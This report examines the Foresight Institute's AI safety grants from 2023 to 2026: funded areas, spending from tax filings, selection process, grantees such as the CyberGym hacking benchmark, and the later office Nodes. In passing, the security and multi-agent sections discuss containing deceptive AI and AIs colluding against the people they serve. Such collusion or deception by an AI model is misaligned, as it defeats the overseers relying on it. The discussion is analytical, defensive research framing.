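# The Foresight Institute's AI safety grants: priorities, selection and recipients, 2023–2026

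## The first grants, 2023–2024: three research areas and what was paid

The Foresight Institute is a San Francisco nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded it in 1986 to focus on nanotechnology, the attempt to build materials and machines with atomic precision. It has since expanded into longevity, neurotechnology, space and computing, and works through grants, events, prizes and fellowships, according to its *About* page. Its Feynman Prize for nanotechnology went to David Baker in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, years before each won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its one-year fellowship has supported 272 people since 2017, according to its 2026 donation page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*. The chief executive, Allison Duettmann, focused her master's degree on AI safety and has hosted AI strategy workshops at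 Foresight every year since 2017.

In August 2023 the Foresight Institute started a program of grants for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Foresight's main concern within the field is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. It expected to give $1–1.2 million a year in three areas it considered underexplored: neurotechnology, computer security, and the behavior of many AIs at once. It wanted projects that could make a difference "within short timelines", meaning even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is only a few years away. According to *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety*, applicants needed only a short summary with a budget, some background on themselves and two references,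 and Foresight aimed to answer within eight weeks. It added a fourth area, research automation, in November 2024, and since late 2025 it has tied its grants to shared offices and computers.

### Who paid for it

The Foresight Institute did not name a donor when it announced the program's launch. Some months later, it mentioned a recurring donation of about $1 million a year dedicated to the program in an appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, but again did not name the donor.

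The original donor remains unidentified. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, is an obvious candidate because it supported Foresight in the same year, but its records suggest that it was not the donor. Its *Foresight Institute* (2023), a grant page from July 2023, shows $1 million for Existential Hope, a Foresight project that promotes hopeful visions of the future. A second page with the same title, published that October, shows $290,000 for Existential Hope and Foresight's Tech Tree program. The institute's *2023 Grants*, a selective list, includes only the smaller grant. The $1 million matches the size of the recurring donation, but this is weaker evidence than the grants' stated purposes, neither of which was AI safety research.

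### Neurotechnology: minds copied from people

Of the three areas, neurotechnology is the furthest from what most researchers mean by AI safety. Its supporters worry that developers will build an AGI whose goals differ from people's and have no reliable way to correct it. Human brains are the only general intelligences known to have human values. A whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to behave as that brain does, should therefore have that person's values without anyone having to specify them. If such emulations arrived before AGI, or alongside it, the world would contain capable software that already had human values. Supporters conclude that funders should try to change the order in which the technologies arrive.

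Foresight gave little detail on how friendly emulations would lower the risk. The name it later gave the area, "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI", suggests that emulations might compete with AGI at its own speed, and that people might keep up with it through brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read or stimulate brain activity and connect it to a computer.

Because copying a brain's full wiring is slow and expensive, Foresight also invited proposals for "lo-fi" emulation, a cheaper substitute in which researchers train a model on behavior and neural recordings. Its Manifund appeal described an even cheaper version, a model of an animal trained on video of its whole life, with no brain data. Foresight later funded a kind of Turing test for such copies, to measure how well a behavioral model reproduces the original organism. Another funded project, unrelated to emulation,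 borrowed an idea from the study of empathy. Its researchers wanted to train AI models to represent themselves and others in similar ways internally, on the hypothesis that this would make the models less inclined to deceive.

The main objection is time, because it is hard to see how human brain emulation could arrive before AGI if AGI is a few years away, as the program assumes. One of Foresight's grants went toward a project by Ed Boyden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania to measure how every neuron in the roundworm *C. elegans* turns its inputs into outputs. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. In 2026 Foresight still described a first complete simulation of the worm's brain as the project's goal.

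Lo-fi emulation eases the timing problem but gives up part of the original argument, which was that an emulation could be trusted because it copied the mechanism that produces a person's values. A model that only imitates behavior may match the person in familiar situations but depart from them in new ones, much as ordinary AI can depart from what its developers intended. Foresight seems to have seen both problems. Its later call for proposals, *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, preferred lo-fi methods "over costly long-term research" and asked for better prediction of behavior outside the conditions a model was trained on. Whatever the technique, even a perfect copy of a person is only as safe as that person would be with unusual speed and power.

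### Security: limiting what an untrusted AI can do

The case for computer security doesn't require confidence in an AI's values. It rests on a difference between physical and digital walls. The chapter *Uphold Voluntarism Digital Defense* explains that a strong enough force can break any physical wall, while near-perfect boundaries are easy to create in software. Modern processors already keep one program out of another's memory, and modern cryptography separates key holders from everyone else. Operating systems and applications built on such boundaries could in principle be secure, though most of today's are not.

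Two ideas turn this into a method for containing AI. Under the first, the principle of least authority, each program gets only the access it needs for its task, so a program for sorting photographs can open the photographs and nothing else. The second is to verify the kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces these limits by controlling every other program's access to the machine. A single error in the kernel can undo all the limits, so the developers of the seL4 kernel proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. If an AI running on such a system were deceptive or broken, it could damage only what it had access to. Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which treats security measures around a model as a second line of defense in case the model itself is misaligned.

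Foresight's 2023 call covered information security for AI, cryptographic tools that would let rival AI developers coordinate, and ways to check a model without exposing private data. It was less specific than the institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which named least authority and seL4. Foresight also announced the Norm Hardy Prize alongside the grants, a yearly $10,000 award for security that ordinary users can manage.

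Containment gets weaker as an AI becomes more useful. Least authority protects people well when a program needs little access, but AI agents are attractive because they can read a person's mail, change their code or spend their money. A proof about the kernel doesn't help if the owner has given the AI access to everything that matters, or if the AI persuades someone to do so.

The other objection is also about time. RAND, the American research organization, concluded that adequately protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, could require investments "starting today" if AI advances quickly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI laboratories at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. It estimates that reaching level 5, enough to resist the most capable states, could take five years of research and massive spending. Defenses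 against weight theft and defenses against a misbehaving AI depend on the same insecure computers. A program with $1 million a year for three areas could not rebuild those computers, but at best could pay for early designs that others might adopt.

Foresight funded reasonable projects, but they were more modest than the argument, and none of them builds a system like seL4. The past projects listed in Foresight Institute's *Security Technologies for Securing AI Systems* include a workshop on the mathematics of "boundaries", a study of the threats that cryptography for AI should guard against, hands-on security training for companies that use language models, and a test of how well language models can hack. Another grant supported OpenMined's work with the UK government's AI safety institute on infrastructure for studying AI systems.

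### Many AIs: cooperation without collusion

Foresight's third area concerns multipolar scenarios, futures in which many AIs, people and institutions hold power and none dominates. The hope is that they can keep each other in check. According to the institute's summary of his talk at a 2024 Foresight workshop, Jeremiah Wagstaff described one version in which a global network of people and aligned AIs would cooperate to defend against misaligned ones. Safety would then depend less on getting one AI exactly right.

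That hope depends on who cooperates with whom, because AIs that are supposed to watch each other might collude against the people they serve. An AI that acts for someone may also pursue its own ends, and its owner may never notice because they cannot see everything it does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Researchers can use game theory to work out which rules would make honest cooperation each party's best choice, then test in simulation whether agents behave as predicted. Foresight sought arrangements that were "Pareto-preferred", meaning that they leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

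Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas used a grant to build benchmarks for groups of AI agents. Jonas Emanuel Müller received support for a web application for Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which decision-makers from government and industry act out how AI might develop.

AI agents can collude without anyone planning it. The UK's AI Security Institute funds research into how competition or collusion among AI agents might emerge "without designer intent", which suggests that designers can't prevent collusion just by choosing the right rules. Simulations of simple agents in a small game can show that a rule fails, but a rule that works on them may not hold for AIs capable enough to find strategies the researchers never considered. This research area also matters less if one developer gains a decisive lead, because there would then be no balance of power to study.

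Foresight acknowledged doubts like these and invited applicants in every area to investigate why the area might not be worth funding, which is unusual in a call for proposals. In the Manifund appeal, it named two likely ways for the program to fail. The first was that most of the projects might turn out worse than expected or miss their milestones. The second was that the three areas might prove unimportant to AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve little. The second is more serious because good selection and close supervision of grantees would not prevent it.

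### The first round

By the time of the appeal, Foresight had funded 10 projects for $440,000, an average of $44,000 each. It said it lacked the money to fund 12 more applications that it had judged worthy of support, which together had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million. It also said it had given many of the successful applicants only the minimum they asked for, and thought the 10 funded projects could have made good use of $2.4 million, more than five times what they received.

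Foresight asked for $1 million, which it said would double what it could distribute, and was willing to take up to $3 million. It would spend 80% of any new money on grants and 20% on administration: assessing applications, checking grantees' backgrounds, paying advisors and transfer fees, and evaluating results. Foresight made all the estimates of unmet need itself while raising funds. They show that the program had plenty of applicants but are poor evidence of how good the unfunded projects were.

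### The 2024 accounts

Foresight's Form 990, the annual public tax return of a US nonprofit, provides firmer numbers. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a page of data from the 2024 return, lists $1,468,345 in grants of all kinds that year. Of this, $778,845 went to US organizations, $596,000 went abroad and $93,500 went to individuals in the United States. For 2022, the last full year before the program, Siviq lists total grants of $109,058.

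Nine of the US grants were for research. They came to $748,845.

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 | Not stated |
| FAR AI | $107,110 | AI safety research |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | Probably Kording's share of the worm project |
| Midfield Security | $90,000 | Not stated |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | Research on AI scenarios and governance |
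| MATS Research | $70,000 | Training for new AI safety researchers |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | Financial administration for AI safety projects |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | Not stated |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 | Neurotechnology, under PK Douglas |

Foresight listed the purpose of all nine grants as "Research grant", so most of the right-hand column describes the recipient rather than the project. The link between the Pennsylvania grant and the worm is an inference from Kording's position there. The remaining $30,000 for US organizations was for general purposes, with $20,000 going to the Open Collective Foundation and $10,000 to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

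Some of these recipients were not obviously neglected by other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists FAR AI twice, for about $3.1 million in total, and the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies for $379,000. Foresight may have paid for particular projects that larger donors had passed over, but the tax return doesn't give enough detail to tell.

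The return does not show who received the $596,000 that went abroad, two-fifths of the total, because nonprofits do not have to name their foreign grantees on it. Foresight's project pages list ETH Zurich, University College London and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology among grantees' institutions, but without amounts or years.

Foresight's audited accounts closely match the return. The Foresight Institute reported $1,521,588 for its "AI Safety Program" in 2024, with salaries on a separate line. Nearly all of the year's grant money therefore seems to have gone through this program, which cannot have paid out much more than $1.5 million.

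Foresight received much more than that, $4.49 million in cryptocurrency, which donors had restricted to AI safety and an endowment. The tax return lists nearly all of it as a single gift, and the public copy omits contributors' names. Although Foresight had told Manifund's donors that it was short of funds, it ended the year with $1,424,369 that it could lawfully spend only on AI safety, almost as much as it had granted in the whole of 2024. The accounts do not show when in the year the money arrived.

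Foresight held a further $2,027,648 as an endowment for whole brain emulation (WBE). Charities normally invest an endowment to provide income over many years, which seems at odds with a program that expects AGI soon. The endowment makes more sense as a hedge in case AGI takes longer than Foresight expects, leaving time for emulation to be useful.

### Less than $2 million a year

Foresight says on its 2026 donation page that its AI safety grants have awarded "between $2M – $5M per year" since August 2023, but its grant totals for 2023 and 2024 are too low to match that range. Its grants of every kind came to less than $1.47 million in 2024. In 2023 they came to $856,909, including grants from the seven months before the program began. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, which uses data from the US tax authority, puts Foresight's total spending in 2023, including salaries and events, at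 $2.62 million. Even if all the grants from both years had gone to AI safety, and all the 2023 grants had been made after the August launch, the program would have paid out about $1.6 million a year through the end of 2024.

Part of the gap might exist because Foresight awarded more in 2024 than it paid. It pays some larger grants in installments that depend on progress, and accountants normally don't record an installment until the grantee has met its conditions. Foresight had few unconditional promises outstanding at the end of the year, since its total liabilities were only $31,949.

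A simpler explanation is that the donation page applies later budgets to earlier years. In November 2024, the Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants* still listed a planned total of $1.5–2 million a year, and Foresight did not announce $4.5–5.5 million until January 2025. The better estimate for the program's first 17 months is $1–2 million a year.

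## The 2025 expansion: how proposals were chosen and what the grants produced

In January 2025, the Foresight Institute raised its annual grant budget from $1.5–2 million to $4.5–5.5 million, soon after adding automated research and forecasting as its fourth funding area. It set no minimum or maximum grant size, and said that earlier grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. The new grant budget exceeded Foresight's total spending in 2024, which was $3.75 million according to ProPublica.

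The amount Foresight paid out in 2025 is unknown because no Form 990 for that year seems to be public yet. In November 2026, Charity Navigator, a site that rates US nonprofits, still relied on the 2024 return. Foresight filed that return in mid-November 2025 and may well have followed the same schedule in 2026, which would explain the delay.

The budget is weak evidence of what Foresight paid. In a mid-2025 newsletter, Foresight said it gave out "$5M in grants each year", but its tax returns for 2023 and 2024 contradict this. To reach even $4.5 million in 2025, it would have had to triple its 2024 total for all grants, not only those for AI safety. It began 2025 with about $1.4 million that donors had restricted to AI safety, so the rest would have had to come from new gifts or from its unrestricted assets, which Siviq puts at $4.67 million.

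### Automating research, and the risk of speeding up AI

The Foresight Institute expects AI to speed up discovery in fields such as neuroscience, biology and materials science. It argues that early choices about how to automate research could shape for decades how people use AI to produce knowledge, so it wants the tools to be open source rather than controlled by a few companies. In its call for proposals, Foresight asked for AI assistants that could review literature, generate hypotheses, and design and run experiments. It was most interested in tools for AI safety work, such as evaluating models or interpreting what happens inside them.

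The argument for using AI in forecasting is that people can't keep forecasts up to date for every technology that matters, let alone for the ways those technologies affect each other, but AI systems could do so around the clock. Long-range forecasts take years to check, so Foresight proposed "past-casting", in which researchers could, for example, train a model only on text from before 2015, ask it what would happen by 2020, and score the answers immediately.

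Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, received a grant for an open-source forecasting bot and research tools that human forecasters could also use. Lovkush Agarwal of the University of Cambridge set out to automate at least one step of AI safety research, such as generating ideas or writing code. According to Foresight Institute's *automating research and forecasting*, Agarwal's project also looked at how safety researchers already use AI and what obstacles they face. Other grantees tested whether debate between different AI assistants makes forecasts more accurate, and used language models to judge how reliable scientific findings are. Foresight has described the aims of these projects but not their results.

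The main objection to this area is that tools for faster research may also speed up the development of more powerful AI. An assistant that designs and runs experiments for a safety researcher can do the same for someone building a stronger model, and open-source developers can't choose who uses their software. Foresight also wanted infrastructure for sharing researchers' working notes so that developers could train future models on them, which would help those models learn to do research. It asked applicants to address dual-use risks and plan against misuse. But a company that used an open research assistant to improve its next model would speed up AI development without misusing the tool in any ordinary sense.

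Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, replied to the same objection in its own call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools. It accepted that such projects might accelerate AI by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores, but it expected the net effect to be positive. It reasoned that the sums were modest and that the projects would apply models to particular tasks without improving the underlying technology. It added that the tools might make models more transparent and better calibrated, so that their stated confidence matched how often they were right. It also said it had defined the call to avoid encouraging "agentic or deceptive" abilities.

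That reply is fairly convincing for Foresight's forecasting grants, but much less so for the AI research assistants it funds, because a system that plans and carries out experiments is agentic by definition. If Foresight's grants are too modest to speed up AI noticeably, they are probably also too modest to speed up safety research, unless they pay for something that AI companies would not build anyway. Agarwal's study of what hinders safety researchers seems more likely to meet that condition than another general research assistant.

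Coefficient Giving closed its call in February 2026 and announced later that month that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It still planned to evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer than it had first announced.

### From application to payment

The first of four application deadlines in 2025 was March 31. Under the January rules, applicants filled in a form with personal details, a project description and references. They requested the amount they thought necessary, and their budgets could be moderate or ambitious, depending on the project's goals and scope. Foresight first checked that each project fell within one of the four areas and met the basic requirements. It called this step "peer review", but its later wording shows that the check took place in-house.

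If the application passed, Foresight sent it to at least three technical advisors. While they read it, the researcher had a 15-minute screening interview and might receive technical questions by email. Foresight promised a decision 8–12 weeks after the deadline, which meant between late May and late June. A researcher rejected at the end of that period had about a week to revise the proposal for the June 30 deadline, usually without personal feedback.

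Successful applicants then had to pass due diligence, which covered criminal proceedings, bankruptcy and any connections to Foresight, along with an itemized budget and a final project plan. Organizations also had to supply documents such as recent financial statements. Foresight usually paid the whole grant at once, except for some larger, multi-year grants. It would cover overhead of up to 10% of direct research costs. Grantees had to report twice a year on how they had spent the money and whether they had met the agreed milestones.

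The Foresight Institute said it would judge proposals by five criteria:

- how far the project could reduce existential risk from AI;
- whether it could make meaningful progress before AGI arrives, with concrete milestones and results within one to three years;
- how well it fitted the program's areas;
- whether the team had the qualifications, experience and resources to do the work;
- whether it combined high risk with a potentially transformative result.

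Foresight did not say how it weighted the criteria, some of which conflict. A speculative project is less likely than a conventional one to produce something concrete in three years. The preference for teams with "proven expertise" also makes it harder to fund unknown people with unusual ideas, the applicants a program for neglected research might most want to find.

Foresight excluded commercial applications of AI, projects outside AI safety, and "general AI alignment research", the last because many other funders already concentrated on it. Foresight would still consider a model trained on brain data to behave more like a person, or a tool that automated alignment research, but not a proposal to do the research itself. Excluding alignment research kept a small program from duplicating larger ones, but it also meant that Foresight would turn down an excellent alignment proposal in favor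 of a weaker proposal in one of its chosen areas.

### Narrower requests in the spring

The January rules were broad, and the list for each area ended by inviting other approaches. In the spring, Foresight replaced them with a request for proposals (RFP) in each area, describing the kinds of project it wanted. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), the revised rules from May, warned that general proposals would face "a far higher standard" and advised against submitting them.

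| Area | January 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and forecasting | AI-enabled research; efficient forecasting methods | Open-source research assistants; continuous forecasting platforms; collaborative modeling |
| Neurotechnology | BCIs; WBE; lo-fi emulation | Brain-aligned AI models; lo-fi emulation; secure BCIs; AI designs based on biology |
| Security | Least authority, seL4-inspired systems and hardened hardware; automated searches for flaws; cryptography for coordination | Automated attack testing; mathematical proofs of software at scale; cryptography for coordination; decentralized or private computing |
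| Many AIs | Game theory; avoiding collusion; principal-agent problems | Detecting collusion or deception; tools for building consensus; cooperative agents; realistic tests |

The new lists favored things that a team could build and test. Working tools for coordination replaced game theory, and whole brain emulation disappeared from the neurotechnology summary, though lo-fi emulation stayed. Both changes suit a program aimed at results within three years. But the focus was still wide, with 39 directions across the four areas by Foresight's count. A $5 million budget split evenly among them would have provided about $128,000 for each, enough for one medium-sized grant a year.

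Foresight also no longer specified in its May rules how many advisors would read a proposal, and it made the interview optional. It gave no reason for these changes, although an increase in applications would be an obvious one.

### Conflicts of interest

Foresight's 2024 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, reports a conflict-of-interest policy that requires officers and directors to disclose any financial interest in a proposed transaction. The return reports no grants to people related to the organization. Applicants must confirm any connections to Foresight as part of due diligence.

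In its published rules, Foresight does not name the technical advisors or say whether an advisor must step aside when a colleague applies. It also does not explain what it does when an applicant turns out to have a connection to Foresight.

Such connections are likely, because Foresight also brings researchers together. Two of the four speakers it announced for its December 2025 conference were Ed Boyden, who received a grant for the worm project, and Andrew Trask of OpenMined, another grantee. In October 2025, Foresight invited about 60 people to a neurotechnology workshop where they could present projects that would be eligible for its grants. This gives people in Foresight's network an advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how large it is. The practice is not improper, and a funder that knows its field may choose better.

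### Measuring AI agents' ability to find software flaws

The best-documented result is probably a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. The Foresight Institute's donation page lists a grant to Dawn Song for "Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Vulnerability Reproduction". The listing does not name a paper or an amount, but the description closely fits CyberGym, which Song's group published in June 2025.

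*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) contains 1,507 security flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 widely used software projects. For each flaw, an AI agent gets a short description and the code from before the repair, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers then run that input on the old and repaired versions of the program. If only the old version fails, the agent has reproduced the right flaw. Scoring is objective because nobody has to judge whether the agent's explanation sounds plausible.

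The best combination of agent and model, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. Agents did worst when the input that had originally exposed the flaw was long. That input was over 100 bytes in about two-thirds of the tasks, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded in less than 8% of those. Agents also found 15 flaws that nobody had reported before, and the researchers told the projects' maintainers about them.

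Scores then rose quickly. The top result was 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. The test conditions differed, because Wang and colleagues had switched off most models' extended reasoning to save money. But in a smaller test, switching it on had added only two or three percentage points, so better models and agents probably account for most of the rise.

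Memorization is harder to rule out. In 2025 the researchers could test for it by comparing a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude did about equally well on both, while GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% on the older flaws to 5.6% on the newer ones. The test no longer works for models trained on more recent data, because the newest flaw in the collection dates from April 2025.

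CyberGym met Foresight's demand for quick results, but it also became outdated quickly. depthfirst argues that small differences near the top now reveal little about real ability, and wants harder tests in which agents find unknown flaws, repair them and avoid false alarms. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, quoting Stanford's warning that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". Even so, CyberGym gave developers and governments useful warning by recording such a steep rise in under a year. It did not make any AI safer by itself, and developers can also use it to improve their models' hacking skills.

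Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025) records a gift to Song's group of $3.39 million over three years, awarded in June 2025, for a broader benchmark covering every stage of a cyberattack. That is about eleven times $300,000, which is near the top of Foresight's usual range. Foresight may have funded the group first, but it has not published the date of its grant.

### Rewriting old code

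CyberGym mostly covers memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. These errors are common in C and C++, older programming languages that leave programmers to manage much of the memory themselves. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them because its compiler rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Herbie Bradley of the University of Cambridge received a Foresight grant for the Great Refactor, a plan to translate C and C++ code into Rust on a large scale.

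This is closer to the original argument for computer security than most of Foresight's earlier grants, because it would remove a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find each one. But a translation must preserve everything that other software relies on, including undocumented behavior, and each project's maintainers must be willing to adopt it. Rust also doesn't prevent logic errors, such as giving the wrong person access to a file.

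The project is still at an early stage. Bradley first proposed it in a 2025 collection by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP later reported that it and other philanthropic funders had given Bradley grants "to explore founding a nonprofit" for the work. Foresight calls the project a focused research organization (FRO), a temporary nonprofit set up to solve one technical problem. Neither IFP nor Foresight has reported how much code the project has translated, so for now the grant has supported planning for a solution that would cost far more to carry out.

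Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford has already published a review from a smaller project in the area of many AIs. It covers unsolved problems in the security of systems with many AI agents and classifies possible threats. A review like this can help a young field agree on what to study, but it does not show that any defense works.

### Can brain emulation meet a three-year deadline?

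Foresight's neurotechnology grants are the hardest to reconcile with its criteria. It has not disclosed the amount, experimental design or any results of its grant for Boyden and Kording's attempt to simulate the brain of the worm *C. elegans*.

Foresight also paid for a report on the state of brain emulation by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons, Isaak Freeman, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov. It announced the report in November 2025 with the question "How far are we from emulating the human brain?" Commissioning the report was sensible because the project was modest enough for a small team to finish in time and addressed the main doubt about the area.

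Other evidence suggests the answer is well over three years. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm's neurons in 1986, yet four decades later Foresight was still funding an attempt to simulate them. Part of the reason, IFP writes in a list of research it would like to see, is that "a wiring diagram alone does not tell you how the circuit behaves". Researchers also need to know the electrical properties of each type of neuron, and for the human nervous system those data are incomplete.

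Nobody yet knows how to read a brain's contents from its structure, either. In mid-2025 Foresight's newsletter advertised a $100,000 prize from another organization, Aspirational Neuroscience, for the first team to decode a single non-trivial memory from a static map of the connections between neurons. An emulation of a particular person would have to reproduce a lifetime of memories, along with the habits and values that are supposed to make it safe.

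AI may speed up neuroscience, so supporters of emulation could argue that past progress is a poor guide. But relying on that speedup weakens the case for emulation as a way to get safe minds before AGI. If emulation needs help from AI that can do most scientific work, it will probably arrive after AGI. It would arrive early enough only if narrower AI tools could solve the remaining problems first.

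Individual grants can still meet the deadline, because Foresight requires milestones within one to three years, not a finished emulation, and a team can measure neurons, write a report or train a lo-fi model in that time. But Foresight's first criterion also requires projects to reduce existential risk "within short timelines", and a project can meet its milestones without doing so. If AGI is as close as the program assumes, lo-fi models and better BCIs have some chance of being useful in time, while a faithful copy of a human brain has very little.

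## Offices, computers and new priorities, late 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, the Foresight Institute announced that it would open offices in San Francisco and Berlin and tie its grants to them. These offices, which it calls Nodes, offer workspace, events and computers as well as money. Foresight said it would give priority to applicants who wanted to take an active part in a Node, and would make money-only grants in "exceptional cases". It would also favor projects that use AI as their main means of making progress, which it calls AI-first.

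The Foresight Institute did this because it thought computing power, talent and decisions about AI were concentrating in a few organizations, which could undermine both innovation and safety. On its donation page, it argues that the companies building the most advanced models make it hard for open science to get the computers it needs, while universities and impatient commercial funders decide what researchers work on. It hopes to counter this with a network of independent sites that share computers, people and results. In a post on the forum LessWrong, it also offered free office space and computing to people without grants.

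San Francisco is an odd place to try to reduce the concentration of talent, since several of the largest AI companies are already there. Favoring people who can work in one of two expensive cities also deters researchers who have visa problems or have families or jobs elsewhere. Foresight relaxes this preference by letting grantees come for short, intensive stays, and it invites other groups to start their own Nodes.

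### Two offices and a partner in Cape Town

Both Nodes officially opened on April 1, 2026, according to *a node managers diary april and may* by Bradley Royes, who manages the Berlin Node. The Berlin Node is in CIC Berlin, a shared office building. Foresight held its San Francisco launch party at The Fold, a venue on 26th Street.

The Foresight Institute's San Francisco office was ready before its computers. The launch party invitation, *Foresight's San Francisco AI Node*, described the computers as still under construction and advertised for a systems administrator to help run them. By the autumn Foresight was offering grantees "access to private compute clusters", but it has not published the clusters' size, so outsiders can't tell what work they could support.

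The Berlin Node soon had a weekly residents' day with a shared lunch, regular AI discussion evenings, and a 12-hour workshop on building AI agents for research. Safe AI Germany held its first in-person event there, and another group, AI Safety Berlin, was about to have nine desks next door. Royes attributes much of the Node's value to chance meetings. For example, two researchers from Ocean Protocol dropped in and stayed for lunch, and by the end of it people were discussing how to bring one of their brain-imaging devices to a July workshop. The evidence that the office is lively comes from its manager after two months, and Foresight has not yet reported any research results from either Node.

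The Nodes also host workshops that can lead to grants. About 60 people attended one in San Francisco in September 2026. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Frontier & Meta Science*, projects begun there could receive Foresight funding, and attendees could stay on at the office for a few weeks. This adds to the advantage that people in Foresight's network already had in 2025.

Foresight's site in Cape Town is a collaboration with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight calls it an "xNode", meaning a community site rather than one of its own offices. It probably joined in the autumn of 2026, because a version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* from early September mentioned only San Francisco and Berlin. Foresight offers suitable partners advice on computing, a little seed money and contact with its network. But it still names only the two original offices when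 it describes its priority for in-person applicants, so people working in Cape Town may not qualify for that priority.

### Smaller grants for more subjects

The program's terms changed twice in 2026.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Call that closed October 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced yearly budget | $4.5–5.5 million | About $3 million | Not stated |
| Usual grant | $10,000 to over $300,000 | $10,000–$100,000 | $30,000–$100,000 |
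| Research areas | Four | Seven | Seven different ones |
| Time to a decision | 8–12 weeks | About two months | About three months |

The smaller budget may not mean Foresight spent less, since its 2025 payments are unknown and $3 million would be about twice what it paid for AI safety in 2024. The new ceiling probably matters more to applicants, since two of Foresight's nine US research grants in 2024 were above $100,000.

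Foresight argues that grants can be small because AI can replace much of a team. It wants applicants to spend on computing and automate their work "instead of large team budgets". This is plausible for software, where AI agents can do much of the work, but a laboratory that slices brains or freezes organs still needs equipment and people to run it.

Five of the seven areas in the first half of 2026 came from the existing program: security, private AI, cooperative AI, tools for science and forecasting, and neurotechnology. The other two, longevity and molecular nanotechnology, were older interests of Foresight's. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the AI safety criteria did not apply to these two areas, and their grants would usually be smaller. The donation page separates the two kinds of grant less clearly, listing longevity, nanotechnology and space among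 the subjects that Foresight's "AI Safety Grants" can support. The $3 million may therefore not all have gone to AI safety.

Foresight named some of the program's donors for the first time, listing Protocol Labs, the venture capital firm Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital alongside private funders it did not identify. Protocol Labs, which develops decentralized computer networks, and 100 Plus Capital, which invests in longevity, work in fields that the program supports. Foresight has not disclosed how much any of the three gave or whether they influence its choices. The Future of Life Institute published a $485,000 grant to Foresight in July 2026, but that grant, like its earlier ones, was for Existential Hope and not for the Nodes.

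The autumn call changed the subjects again, to three areas: local compute, coordination and accountability, and AI-first science. Security no longer had its own area, and neither did research automation and forecasting, although the security area had produced CyberGym, the program's best-documented result. Foresight said that other areas also mattered but that it had chosen ones it considered neglected and was "uniquely suited to funding". That is a reasonable judgment for security, because larger donors now pay for much of the same work.

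### Computers that people own

Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*. Researchers who rent from them risk exposing their data, paying steeply rising prices, or losing access if the company or a government finds a better use for the machines. Foresight thinks people will soon need AI to work and pursue their goals, so those without computing power will have little say in the future. It therefore wants people to have local compute, meaning computers for running AI that they own and control themselves.

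The call was for designs of small clusters that are cheap, secure and easy to run, and a business plan for selling them widely. One example was a prototype that an average person could set up at home. Owners might recover some of the cost by selling idle time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though a machine that processes strangers' requests is harder to keep private.

The argument is strong for science. The linguist Styler, of the University of California, San Diego, points out that researchers who use a company's model over the internet can't confirm that it is the same model they used the day before. They also can't run a controlled experiment, because they can't change one part of the model and keep the rest fixed. A model on their own computer stays the same until they change it.

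Local compute does less to reduce the concentration of power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that universities are "essentially unable" to access the most advanced systems, and that training a new version of one can cost billions of dollars. A home cluster won't change that, but it can run a model that somebody else has trained and released, which protects its owner if a cloud provider raises prices or closes an account. The owner still depends on the few organizations that can afford to train good models and are willing to release them.

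The main objection to local compute is that it may spread dangerous abilities. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Nobody can do this on a private computer, and the owner of a downloaded model may be able to remove its safeguards by retraining it. Even Thinking Machines Lab, which releases models for anyone to download, acknowledges in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) that the skills a model needs to find and fix software flaws can also help attackers, with similar trade-offs in chemistry and biology. The company suspects that some skills, such as detecting attacks, help defenders more. It is offering researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work that includes testing whether developers can strengthen those skills selectively.

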